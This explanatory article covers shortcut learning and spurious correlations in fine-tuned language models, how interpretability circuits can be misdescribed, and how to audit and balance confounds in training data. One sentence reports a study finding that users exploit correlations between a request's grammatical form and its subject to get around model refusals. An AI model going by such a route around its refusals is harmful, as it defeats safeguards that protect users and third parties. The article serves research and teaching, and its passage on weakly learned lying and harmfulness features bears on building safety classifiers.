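# Spurious features in training data and misleading circuits in fine-tuned language models

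## Shortcuts, confounds and circuits in a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller dataset, usually to fit the model to one task or one kind of behaviour. These datasets tend to contain unintended regularities, and a model can score well by learning one of them instead of the task. Researchers can look for the rule a model has actually learned through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. An important risk with fine-tuned models is that researchers can find the parts of the network that produce the answers and still misdescribe what those parts compute.

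Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, and in the training data one actor's name appears mostly in positive reviews. The reviewer's opinion is the *core feature*, the property of the input that should determine the label. The actor's name is a *surface feature*, an easily read property such as a word, a format, a position or a length. It is also a *confound*, because it correlates with the label in this dataset but isn't what the task is about. If the fine-tuned model answers "positive" largely because the name is there, it has learned a *shortcut*, a rule that uses the confound in place of the core feature. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted actors' names into film reviews so that the names correlated with the labels, and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned to use them as shortcuts.

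A confound is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut only if the model relies on it. Models often rely on a confound that is easier to learn than the core feature, but not always, so an analyst who finds one in the dataset still has to show that the model uses it.

Ordinary testing seldom shows which rule a model has learned. Test reviews usually come from the same collection as the training reviews, so the name points to the right answer there too. Telling the two rules apart takes a *conflict input*, on which the confound and the core feature point to different answers, such as a scathing review of a film with the popular actor in it. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) shows how much results on the two kinds of test can differ. Its task is to choose among options that each have a name and a description. A fine-tuned model got 86.4% right with the original names. It did nearly as well without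 the descriptions (83.8%) and with bare letters in place of the names (85.3%), so either the names or the descriptions were enough to do well. When the names were swapped so that they disagreed with the descriptions, the model followed the name on 58.8% of the items and the description on 33.1%. Fine-tuning had raised ordinary accuracy by about 17 points and slightly increased the name's influence on the model's choices.

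*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a confound can get into a dataset, any of which could explain why the actor's name correlates with positive reviews. The name and the label may share a common cause, if the actor picks good scripts and good scripts earn praise. The label may produce the feature, if reviewers who enjoyed a film are more likely to mention its star. Or the selection may be skewed, if whoever gathered the reviews took many of them from a fan site. In causal statistics, only the common cause counts as a confounder, but using "confound" for all three is useful when analysing the finished model, because the training data contain the same correlation in each case. Data are *confound-balanced* when a specified confound no longer predicts the label, for instance because the actor's name appears equally often in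 positive and negative reviews.

A correlation can be spurious without being an error in the data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of a model that sorts pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear against water more often, both in the world and in the dataset. The background is spurious only because the task is to classify the bird, and it would be the core feature if the task were to sort the pictures by habitat.

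The idea of a shortcut is older than language models. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language. Psychologists who study animals call the general pattern unintended cue learning. Machine learning researchers described it under names such as "dataset bias" and "covariate shift" until Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped the cases under the term "shortcut". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell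 to chance when location stopped helping. People would have used shape, but nothing in the training images favoured shape over location. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, use the now common phrase "spurious correlation" for a link between non-essential features and labels that tends to change when the data change. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) criticises the field's lack of a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

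### Inside the transformer

GPT-2, like most current language models, is a transformer. It splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, each containing attention heads and an MLP block. An *attention head* moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on and brings over a weighted mixture of their information. An *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) works on each position separately. Eshuijs and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, compare the MLP blocks to dictionaries from which the model retrieves knowledge, for example about the person behind a name.

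Neither sort of component replaces the vector at a position. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running total is the *residual stream*. Write $x^l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$, $a^l$ for the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and $m^l$ for the output of its MLP block. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the layer computes

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + a^l + m^l.$$

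After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. The film-review task uses only two logits, one for each label, so an analyst can summarize the model's prediction with the *logit difference*, the logit of one label minus the logit of the other.

This layout makes shortcuts easier to find. The final vector is a sum, so an analyst can estimate the direct effect of each head or MLP block on the verdict. MLP blocks work on one position at a time, so a name in the middle of a review can affect the verdict at the end only through attention heads. But there are many candidates to check. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model of modest size, has 28 layers of 28 heads each, for a total of 784 heads, and the connections between them add more candidates.

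### Circuits and the tests behind them

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), treats a circuit as a set of nodes and edges. The nodes are typically attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge represents the flow of information between two of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuit research to a 2020 article by Olah and colleagues, after which others extended it to language models. It also reports recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims.

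The main tool for finding a circuit is *activation patching*. An activation is whatever a component computes on a particular input. The analyst prepares a *counterfactual pair*, two inputs that differ in one chosen property, such as two copies of a review, one with the popular actor's name and one with a neutral name of the same length. The analyst runs the model on both versions and stores the activations from the second. The analyst then runs the model on the first version again, replacing one component's activation with the stored one. If the logit difference changes a lot from the first run, that component carries information that depends on the name.

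*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two directions of patching. Noising puts an activation from the altered input into a normal run to test whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts a normal activation into a run on the altered input to test whether the component is sufficient. In both directions, the pair of inputs limits what the analyst can find. If only the actor's name is swapped, patching traces the name. To trace the opinion, the analyst needs a pair that keeps the actor and turns the praise into complaint. Mueller and colleagues hold that the altered, or counterfactual, input largely defines the task.

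*Ablation* is a blunter test in which the analyst replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and measures what the model can no longer do. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, prefer the average in one respect, since zeros may push the network into states that never occur in normal use. They also point out that ablation can make a head look inactive when another head does the same job, because removing either one changes little, while removing both changes a lot. A related but narrower method, *attention knockout*, blocks attention between chosen tokens in chosen layers, for example from the last token back to the actor's name.

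Once the analyst has a candidate circuit, the usual score for it is *faithfulness*, the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces when the analyst ablates everything else. Mueller and colleagues use a normalised form:

$$f(C, N; m) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $N$ is the full model, $C$ the circuit, $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated, and $m$ the quantity of interest, in their case a logit difference. A value of 0 means the circuit matches the fully ablated model on $m$, and a value of 1 means it matches the full model. If the full model favours "positive" by 4.0, the circuit alone by 3.1 and the fully ablated model by 0.4, then faithfulness is $(3.1 - 0.4)/(4.0 - 0.4) = 0.75$.

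The faithfulness score can rise above 1, because a circuit may leave out components that work against the answer. Partly for this reason, Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two measures, both computed across circuits of many sizes. The first gives higher scores to methods that find components which improve performance. The second measures how far a circuit departs from the full model in either direction. They recommend the second for explaining the whole algorithm, including bad behaviour, so it is better suited to studying shortcuts.

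### Three ways a circuit can mislead

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, ranks patching and ablation as the gold standard for locating a behaviour inside a model. These methods show that certain components drive the output on certain inputs, but not what those components compute. Answering that second question depends on two datasets that are easily confused: the *training data*, which shaped the model, and the *analysis inputs*, the examples on which the analyst finds and tests the circuit. Either can be confounded without the other being so.

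Confounded training data can lead an analyst to find the right circuit but describe it wrongly. Suppose the film-review model has learned the name rule, and an analyst who doesn't know this isolates a handful of components that reproduce most of the logit difference. The analyst reports that these components detect sentiment, but although the measurements are sound, the components detect an actor's name. Kadem and Zheng distinguish plausible explanations, which match what people expect, from faithful ones, which match what the model does. The sentiment explanation is plausible because sentiment was the task. A faithfulness score will not catch the mistake because it compares the circuit with the model, not with the task.

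Conflict inputs can reveal a shortcut if the analyst suspects the right confound. Eshuijs and colleagues knew what to look for because they had planted the names themselves, but few people have that advantage with somebody else's model. The analyst also needs to check that the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes, because a shortcut produces mistakes on conflict inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested existing circuits on their models' wrong answers and found that they often reproduced these less well than the correct ones. A check that takes more work is a *matched training pair*. The analyst trains two models by the same recipe, on datasets that differ only in the balance of one confound, and compares their internals.

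Confounded analysis inputs can mislead researchers even when the training data is sound. If two properties occur together across the inputs, a component that responds to one can easily be mislabeled as responding to the other. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) reports an early example. The researchers fed sentences to BERT, an earlier language model, and read the ones that most strongly activated a chosen neuron in the final layer. These sentences suggested one simple concept. When the researchers used a second dataset, the same neuron seemed to encode something else, and a third dataset suggested yet another concept, though the model hadn't changed. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also attributes the problem partly to the choice of dataset, but partly to the habit of looking only at the most activating inputs.

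Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, gives a fuller example involving attention heads that supposedly carry social bias. Alam audited a method that scores each head on responses labelled fair or unfair and ablates the heads that score high only on the unfair ones. The questions pressed a model to choose between two social groups. Picking a group counted as unfair and declining counted as fair, but declining also takes more words. Alam therefore mapped the heads again using response length alone. The correlation between the length map and the bias map was −0.95 on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and −0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four further correlational checks also indicated that the heads tracked length.

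They did not. On Qwen, Alam kept the selected heads fixed and changed the prompts to ask for either detailed or one-sentence answers, which broke the link between length and label. Among the one-sentence answers, length explained 1% of the variation in the head score. The fairness label still correlated strongly with the score, but in 59 of 60 of those answers the label coincided with the presence of a group's name, partly because the labelling rule searched for such names, so no analysis of those answers could separate the two. Across all the answers, the choice of prompt explained about 64% of the variation, more than length and label together. An analyst could make a similar mistake with a film-review model that does weigh the reviewer's opinion. If opinion and name always agree in the reviews used for the analysis, the analyst could report a "name head" in a model that has no such shortcut.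 Reviews taken straight from a confounded training file may be consistent with both readings, that the model uses the name or that it uses the opinion.

A circuit search can also return different circuits for different inputs when the underlying mechanism is the same. Makou and colleagues studied a simple copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the pretraining data, plus a mixed control, and ran an automatic circuit search three times per condition on five models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but other results suggest that the models did not use a separate mechanism for rare tokens. Connections found only in one band's circuits also helped on the other bands, and in every model except the smallest,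 a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits.

Makou and colleagues call the mismatch "phantom specialization". They attribute it to networks often having several routes to the same result. The search keeps only some of them, and a small difference in the inputs can change which ones. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the circuits in these models differed in function as well as structure. They did not look for specialisation at individual token positions or inside single components, so the negative result covers only connections between whole components. An analyst who finds one circuit on reviews with the actor's name and another on reviews without it faces the same ambiguity,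 and has to run each circuit on the other set of reviews before concluding that the model treats the two sets differently.

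## How a correlated surface feature becomes the learned rule

Training changes a model's weights in whatever direction reduces its errors fastest, and relying on a confound can reduce them faster than relying on the core feature. A classifier with two weights, which can be solved by hand, shows how this happens.

### A classifier with two weights

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a positive film review and $-1$ for a negative one. The classifier receives two numbers for each review. The first, $x_c$, represents the core feature, the reviewer's opinion, which always agrees with the label, so $x_c = a_c y$. The second, $x_s$, represents the confound, the actor's name, which agrees with the label with probability $r$, so $x_s = a_s y$ with probability $r$ and $x_s = -a_s y$ otherwise. The scales $a_c$ and $a_s$ set how large each feature is in the input. The classifier computes the logit $z = w_c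 x_c + w_s x_s$ and answers "positive" when $z > 0$. Training minimises the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-yz})$, which shrinks as the logit moves further towards the correct side of zero.

With learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta \, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-yz)\, y x\right],$$

where $\sigma(-yz)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. Both weights start at zero, so this probability is ½ for every review. The name pushes its weight up in a share $r$ of the reviews and down in the remaining $1-r$, which leaves a net push of $2r-1$. The first step is therefore

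$$\Delta w_c = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\, a_c, \qquad \Delta w_s = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\, a_s (2r-1).$$

A feature's contribution to the logit is its weight times its scale, so the contributions of name and opinion start to grow in the ratio

$$\frac{a_s^2\,(2r-1)}{a_c^2}.$$

Scale affects a feature's contribution twice, because a larger feature gets a larger weight and that weight is then multiplied by a larger number. If $a_c = 1$ and $a_s = 3$, the name is three times as large in the input as the opinion.

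| Agreement $r$ between name and label | Initial ratio, name to opinion | Solution after unlimited training | Accuracy of the name rule on ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | opinion only | 50% |
| 0.95 | 8.1 | opinion only | 95% |
| 1 | 9 | 9 to 1 for the name | 100% |

At $r = 0.95$ the opinion is the better predictor, but the name's contribution grows about eight times as fast as the opinion's. After the first step the model gets every conflict input wrong. At these scales, the name contributes more than the opinion early in training whenever $r$ exceeds 5/9, so even a weak correlation can produce this effect.

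Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive the same kind of condition for neural networks, using an approximation that makes training tractable to analyze. The network learns the surface feature first when $\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$, where $\beta^s$ is the strength of the surface feature, $\beta^c$ is the strength of the core feature and $\alpha$ is the share of examples that follow the correlation. For a while, its expected loss on examples that break the correlation is then higher than random guessing would give. They also trained an image classifier on the waterbird pictures and found that its response to the background alone rose much faster than its response to the bird alone.

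Once the model has learned the name, it also learns the opinion more slowly. *Complexity Matters* (2024) estimates that this learning slows to $4r(1-r)$ times its earlier speed, which is 0.19 at $r = 0.95$, and the two-weight example shows why. A model that makes the best use of the name alone gives the wrong label a probability of only 5% on the 95% of reviews that follow the correlation, so those reviews now change its weights little. Each of the remaining reviews has a large effect, but they make up only 5% of the data, so the average error signal falls from 0.5 to 0.095.

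The long-run result depends on whether the correlation has any exceptions. If it has none ($r = 1$), every review changes both weights in the same proportion, so the contributions stay at 9 to 1 throughout training. The same ratio holds in the *maximum-margin solution*, the smallest set of weights that puts every training example at least a fixed distance on the right side of the boundary. If that distance is 1, the weights are 0.1 for the opinion and 0.3 for the name, and they contribute 0.1 and 0.9. On a conflict input the two contributions have opposite signs, so the logit is 0.8 in the name's favour. The model therefore follows the name, and further training only makes it more confident.

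At any $r$ below 1, the training data contain some conflict inputs, and the maximum-margin solution has to get those right too. The smallest weights that do so are 1 for the opinion and 0 for the name. Gradient descent approaches this solution extremely slowly. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that, on this two-feature task, the surface feature's contribution relative to the core feature's shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. In the paper's experiments, the surface feature's share of the weights seemed to stall, at a higher level for stronger correlations. Fine-tuning usually stops long before the weights get close to the maximum-margin solution.

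### What the two-weight example leaves out

Real text is full of irrelevant detail that a model can memorise, but the example has none. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added 298 dimensions of random noise to a similar linear task. The core feature still determined the label, while the surface feature was ten times as large and matched the label 90% of the time. They trained a model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the surface feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on the test, and its test accuracy was still not above chance after 50,000 passes over the training data.

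The model had used the surface feature for the roughly 900 training examples that followed the correlation and memorised the noise in the other 100 or so. Memorising noise is easy in high dimensions. If the model adds up the noise patterns of the exceptions, each exception gains a margin that grows with the number of dimensions $d$, while the disturbance to the other examples grows only with $\sqrt{d}$. Puli and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, even the maximum-margin solution relies more on the surface feature than on the core feature. The hopeful result for $r$ below 1 therefore doesn't hold for such data, even though the model had fewer weights than training examples.

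The same failure can occur without pure noise when the core feature is spread over many dimensions. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier trained on images of handwritten digits needs larger weights to separate more examples by shape. It can keep its weights smaller by using the surface feature for the majority and learning just enough about shape to classify the few exceptions. To isolate the effect of numbers, they also took a balanced image dataset and copied the examples that followed the correlation until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying adds no new information, but the neural networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the surface feature.

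The example also assumes that the core feature predicts the label perfectly. If some reviews were mislabelled or ambiguous, even an ideal classifier would gain from using the name. The example can't reproduce the cases in which small transformers generalise better from imbalanced data than from balanced data. For a language model, the biggest omission is probably pretraining. A fine-tuned model starts with weights that already represent opinions, names, languages and much else, and it can change those representations as it learns. No parameter in the model corresponds to $a_s$, so researchers have to find out by experiment which features act as the large ones.

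### Perfect correlation leaves the rule open

When the name agrees with the label in every training review, the name rule, the opinion rule and any mixture of the two give the same answers on all of them. The training data therefore contain no evidence for one rule over another, and more data of the same kind would add none. The learning procedure and the way the model represents its inputs determine which rule the model learns. In the linear example, swapping the two scales would make the model follow the opinion when it conflicts with the name, without changing the labels or the perfect training accuracy.

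*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a model trained to sort birds gets only images and labels, not an explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. The survey also rejects definitions that call a correlation spurious only when it is imperfect.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) shows how easily filtering a dataset can make a surface feature predict the label perfectly. From a collection of restaurant reviews, the researchers built a training set of 4,038 examples by keeping only the positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and the negative ones that didn't. The model learned to predict a positive review when ambiance was mentioned. Negative reviews that mentioned ambiance and positive ones that didn't were common in the source, but the filter had removed them all from the training data. The matching test set contained 4,279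 of these counterexamples.

Conflict inputs make up a fraction $1-r$ of a held-out test set from the same source. At $r = 1$ there are none, so a model that follows the name and ignores the opinion scores 100%. At $r = 0.95$, a test set of 200 reviews contains about ten conflict inputs. The same model gets them all wrong and scores about 95%, so it looks like a good classifier with a normal error rate. A larger test set would measure its accuracy more precisely but wouldn't reveal that it follows the name.

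### Which of two features wins

A recent set of experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, measured which rule a model learns when the data allow two. The researchers defined 37 features with two values each. Some were superficial, such as capital letters, a planted word, or "leetspeak" (digits in place of certain letters). Others concerned style, the structure of the text, or content, including whether a passage lied, gave harmful advice or flattered the user. For each pair of features they built a two-by-two grid and trained only on one diagonal:

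| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | training, class X | test |
| **English** | test | training, class Y |

The two training cells fit two rules, one about language and one about code. The rules disagree on every input in the off-diagonal cells, so the model's answers there show which rule it has learned. The fine-tuned model sorted by language. The researchers could build valid grids for 663 pairs and trained on both diagonals of each, for a total of 1,326 contests. Another language model wrote most of the passages, and both classes drew on the same pool of topics so that topic would not indicate the class.

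They scored each contest by the model's average log-odds in the two test cells, positive if it followed feature A and negative if it followed feature B. The unit is the nat, and a score of 10 nats means odds of about 22,000 to 1. They then gave every feature a single number, its *strength* $s$, chosen so that

$$\text{score}(A, B) \approx s_A - s_B.$$

The researchers fitted strengths, which work much like chess ratings, to all but one pair and then predicted the winner of the missing contest. For fine-tuned models, they picked the right winner 92.4% of the time. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases.

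Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest, which is a problem for anyone training a classifier to detect such behaviour. If the lies in the training data share a certain tone, the classifier will probably learn the tone instead. In a 27-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, harmfulness most of all, but they mostly remained among the weakest.

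The researchers ran the same contests with *probes*, which are simple linear classifiers trained on a model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed. For probes, one quantity predicts the winner well: how far the feature moves the model's average activations. The reason is close to the arithmetic of the linear example. Suppose that switching feature A shifts the average activation by a vector $d_A$, and switching feature B shifts it by $d_B$. On the training diagonal both switch together, so the probe learns the direction $d_A + d_B$. A test cell with A switched one way and B the other lies at $(d_A - d_B)/2$ from the centre, and the probe's score there is

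$$(d_A + d_B)\cdot\frac{d_A - d_B}{2} = \frac{\lVert d_A\rVert^2 - \lVert d_B\rVert^2}{2}.$$

The feature with the larger shift becomes the learned rule, and the squares of the two shifts correspond to $a_s^2$ and $a_c^2$. Real activations follow this only roughly, because features don't simply add together.

Fine-tuned models are less predictable. Their feature ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the ranking for probes that average over the whole passage. Features consisting of a single planted mark ranked much higher in fine-tuning than their small effect on the average activations would suggest. The researchers couldn't establish why, but suspected that fine-tuning can teach the model to attend to one informative token, whose effect would be diluted by averaging over a passage. In line with this, activation differences at the last token, where the model is about to answer, tracked the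 fine-tuning strengths better (0.85) than differences averaged over the passage (0.63).

When the prompt named the feature to classify by, fine-tuned models usually shifted towards it, even if they had favoured the other feature. Probes barely shifted, although the passages they read came after the same instruction. Exaggerating the weaker feature, for instance by making every sentence of a passage an absurd lie, shifted fine-tuned models by 3.7 nats on average and probes by 0.22. This reversed 58% of the close contests in fine-tuning but only one of the 663 for probes. It did not change the outcome of the clear contests. For example, a model that had learned to sort by emotional tone still did so when every sentence of the unemotional passages was false.

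A feature's strength score therefore helps predict what a model will learn from fine-tuning, but not reliably. Sometimes the result depended on how the researchers paired the features in the training data. The model learned mood when it was trained on confident, happy texts against hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the moods were swapped. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the training runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly everything. Retraining on the same data also sometimes changed which feature the model learned, so a rule found in one run may not appear in the next.

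When the researchers broke the perfect correlation by adding one of the off-diagonal cells to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, the model also got the remaining cell right in 69% of the pairs. The model failed systematically once the gap in strength between the two features passed about 12.7 nats.

The fine-tuning ranking held up fairly well on four other models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.92. It was also similar when the researchers trained the model to behave differently on the two classes instead of labelling them. The work is informal, though, and the broad ranking deserves more trust than the result of any single contest. AI agents did most of the work under human direction, and the write-up's author gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right and expected at least one conclusion to be wrong.

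### Annotation artifacts in natural language inference

Researchers designed those grids to contain a confound, but much of the earlier evidence comes from datasets with unintended confounds. The best-known cases are in *natural language inference* (NLI), where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the large NLI training sets, SNLI (2015) and MNLI (2018), and fell into habits, such as writing "Nobody is sleeping" as a quick way to contradict "A man is sleeping".

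Gururangan and colleagues (2018) described patterns in natural language inference data that they called annotation artifacts. Negation words in the hypothesis were correlated with the label "contradiction", so a model could often guess the label without reading the premise. The pattern is still easy to reproduce. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trained a model on hypotheses alone and listed the words the model associated most strongly with each label. The words for contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never", with an average confidence of 0.84. The words for the neutral label were vaguer, such as "person" and "something", with an average confidence of 0.62.

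McCoy and colleagues (2019) turned to a confound that involves both sentences. In MNLI, a hypothesis that shares most of its words with the premise is usually entailed by it. They built a test set called HANS to catch models that rely on this. It targets three related rules, each of which treats a hypothesis as entailed:

- **Lexical overlap:** all its words occur in the premise. "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer thanked the judge".
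- **Subsequence:** it is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The judge near the lawyer slept" does not entail "The lawyer slept".
- **Constituent:** it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the judge slept, the lawyer left" does not entail "The judge slept".

HANS is a large dataset in which half the examples are conflict inputs and the rules give the right answer on the other half. A model that always follows the rules would label every example an entailment and score 50%.

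### Shortcuts in recent fine-tuned models

In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), baseline models fine-tuned on MNLI still labelled 94.7% of the HANS examples as entailments. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025), Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller fine-tuned BERT in the standard way on three tasks, then tested it on ordinary data and on data where the usual shortcuts fail. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 62.4% on MNLI, from 88.4% to 55.9% on fact-checking, and from 90.2% to 33.8% on recognising duplicate questions.

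Larger models did only slightly better. T5-large, a 2019 model, scored 77.8% on HANS, and a version about four times its size scored 78.9%. On a test of sentence pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, the same two models scored 50.1% and 51.2%. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found no benefit from scale in models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned these models to answer "I don't know" about people they had no facts on. Stronger spurious correlations in the data led to worse factual recall and fewer of these refusals at every model size.

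All these models are small or old by current standards. The Qwen experiments extend the evidence to 32 billion parameters, though the researchers had planted the confounds. Some evidence for the largest models comes from instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on correlations between the grammatical form of a request and its subject area, and that users can exploit this to get around refusals. The researchers saw accuracy drop across subject areas in GPT-4o and Llama 4 as well. They call those two results speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on the dataset that contains the correlation, and outsiders usually can't confirm what a commercial model was trained on.

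Poor results on unfamiliar data are not enough to show that a model has learned a shortcut. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that models fine-tuned on NLI datasets generally match people on held-out examples from the same dataset but do much worse than people on inference across specialised fields. A shortcut could cause that gap, but so could a lack of knowledge about those fields.

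Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested for shortcuts more directly. In MNLI the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with contradiction, but this correlation doesn't show whether a model relies on the word. They therefore had a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspected surface feature without changing the relation between the sentences, and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. BERT depended on 9 of the 10 features they tested, and RoBERTa, a similar model with a different pretraining recipe, depended on 6. The features tied to contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, even though both had been fine-tuned on the same data. The sentiment data contained correlated features, but the method found none that the sentiment classifiers used.

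## Finding and balancing confounds in a fine-tuning dataset

An analyst can audit the training data before fine-tuning a model. The audit can narrow down which rule the model might learn, but it can't establish which one the model has learned. The analyst lists candidate surface features, tabulates each one against the label, trains a classifier on the surface features alone or on part of the input, and inspects which features that classifier uses.

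### Tabulating features against the label

The list of possible confounds begins with features a program can count, such as words, names, length, punctuation and formatting. The history of the dataset can reveal others. If most of the positive reviews came from one website, the site belongs on the list even if no review mentions it, because a model may recognize the site's house style. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library, deals with confounding by data source.

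For a feature with few possible values, a table of counts is enough. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the counts for MNLI, where the feature is the presence of "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" in the hypothesis:

| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word | 11,158 | 1,521 | 1,992 |
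| No negation word | 57,498 | 67,376 | 66,630 |

Contradictions make up 76% of the examples with a negation word and 30% of those without one, but only 7% of all examples contain such a word. A classifier using only the presence of a negation word would therefore reach at most 38% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. A feature can strongly predict the label where it occurs and still add little to overall accuracy.

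A dataset contains too many words for anyone to read a table for each. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a statistical test instead. Let $n$ be the number of times a word occurs, $\hat p$ the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and $p_0$ the share expected if the word carried no information. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

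Suppose half of all reviews are positive. A word that occurs in 20 reviews, 16 of them positive, has a $z$ of 2.7. A word that occurs in 10,000 reviews, 5,300 of them positive, has a $z$ of 6. Testing thousands of words produces some high values by chance, so the threshold has to be strict. It is about 5 for a vocabulary of 28,000 words and a 1% risk of any false alarm. Only the common word passes, although the rare word is more strongly associated with the label.

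In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found many more of these correlations than earlier methods had, because those methods ranked words by strength of association alone. The words with the highest $z$ for the neutral label were "for" and "to". To test whether such weak cues affect models, they gave fine-tuned models single-word inputs and compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ for a label with the 50 lowest. In a model trained on SNLI, the high-scoring words made their label 8 to 15 percentage points more probable on average. The difference was only 2 points in a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size. One-word inputs are unnatural, though, and the same words may affect predictions less inside a sentence.

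For numerical features such as length, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists Pearson's correlation coefficient, which measures linear relationships, and two rank-based coefficients. All three can be near zero if very short and very long reviews both tend to be negative, so it is safer to also divide the reviews into length bands and count the labels in each.

Researchers can act on the test most easily while they are still building the dataset. *Jamp* (2023), a Japanese dataset of inferences involving time, is generated from templates. Its creators ran the test during generation and changed the words and templates that revealed the label.

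### Classifiers that see only the surface

Separate tables for each feature miss cues that predict the label only in combination, so the next step is to train a classifier on all the listed features together and test it on held-out examples. With two equally common labels and no usable confound, its accuracy should be about 50%. A decision tree or small neural network suits this test better than a linear classifier, which can't detect some combinations.

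A classifier trained on a list of candidate features can only find confounds that someone thought to list, but one trained on part of the raw input can find others. In natural language inference, for example, a model that sees only the hypothesis and scores well above chance (one third) has found a confound. This method only works if the chosen part shouldn't determine the label. The opening sentence of a film review often states the reviewer's opinion, so a classifier that predicts the label from that sentence may have learned the intended task.

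Even if a hypothesis-only model scores near chance, the dataset may still contain confounds. The model is given only the hypothesis, so it can't use cues that depend on both sentences, such as the word overlap between premise and hypothesis that HANS targets.

If the classifier beats chance, the analyst checks which features it relies on. In a linear classifier, the largest weights indicate these features. With other classifiers, the analyst can remove one feature at a time, retrain, and see how far accuracy falls. It also helps to read the examples the classifier gets confidently wrong, since many will be conflict inputs.

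### An audited reasoning dataset

Vompa and Tammet (2026) published an unusually complete audit in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. Their models receive a list of facts and if-then rules and must judge whether a further statement, the query, can be proved from them. A program generates the problems at random, so the data can't contain human writing habits. Even so, provable problems tended to contain more rules and mention the query more often than unprovable ones.

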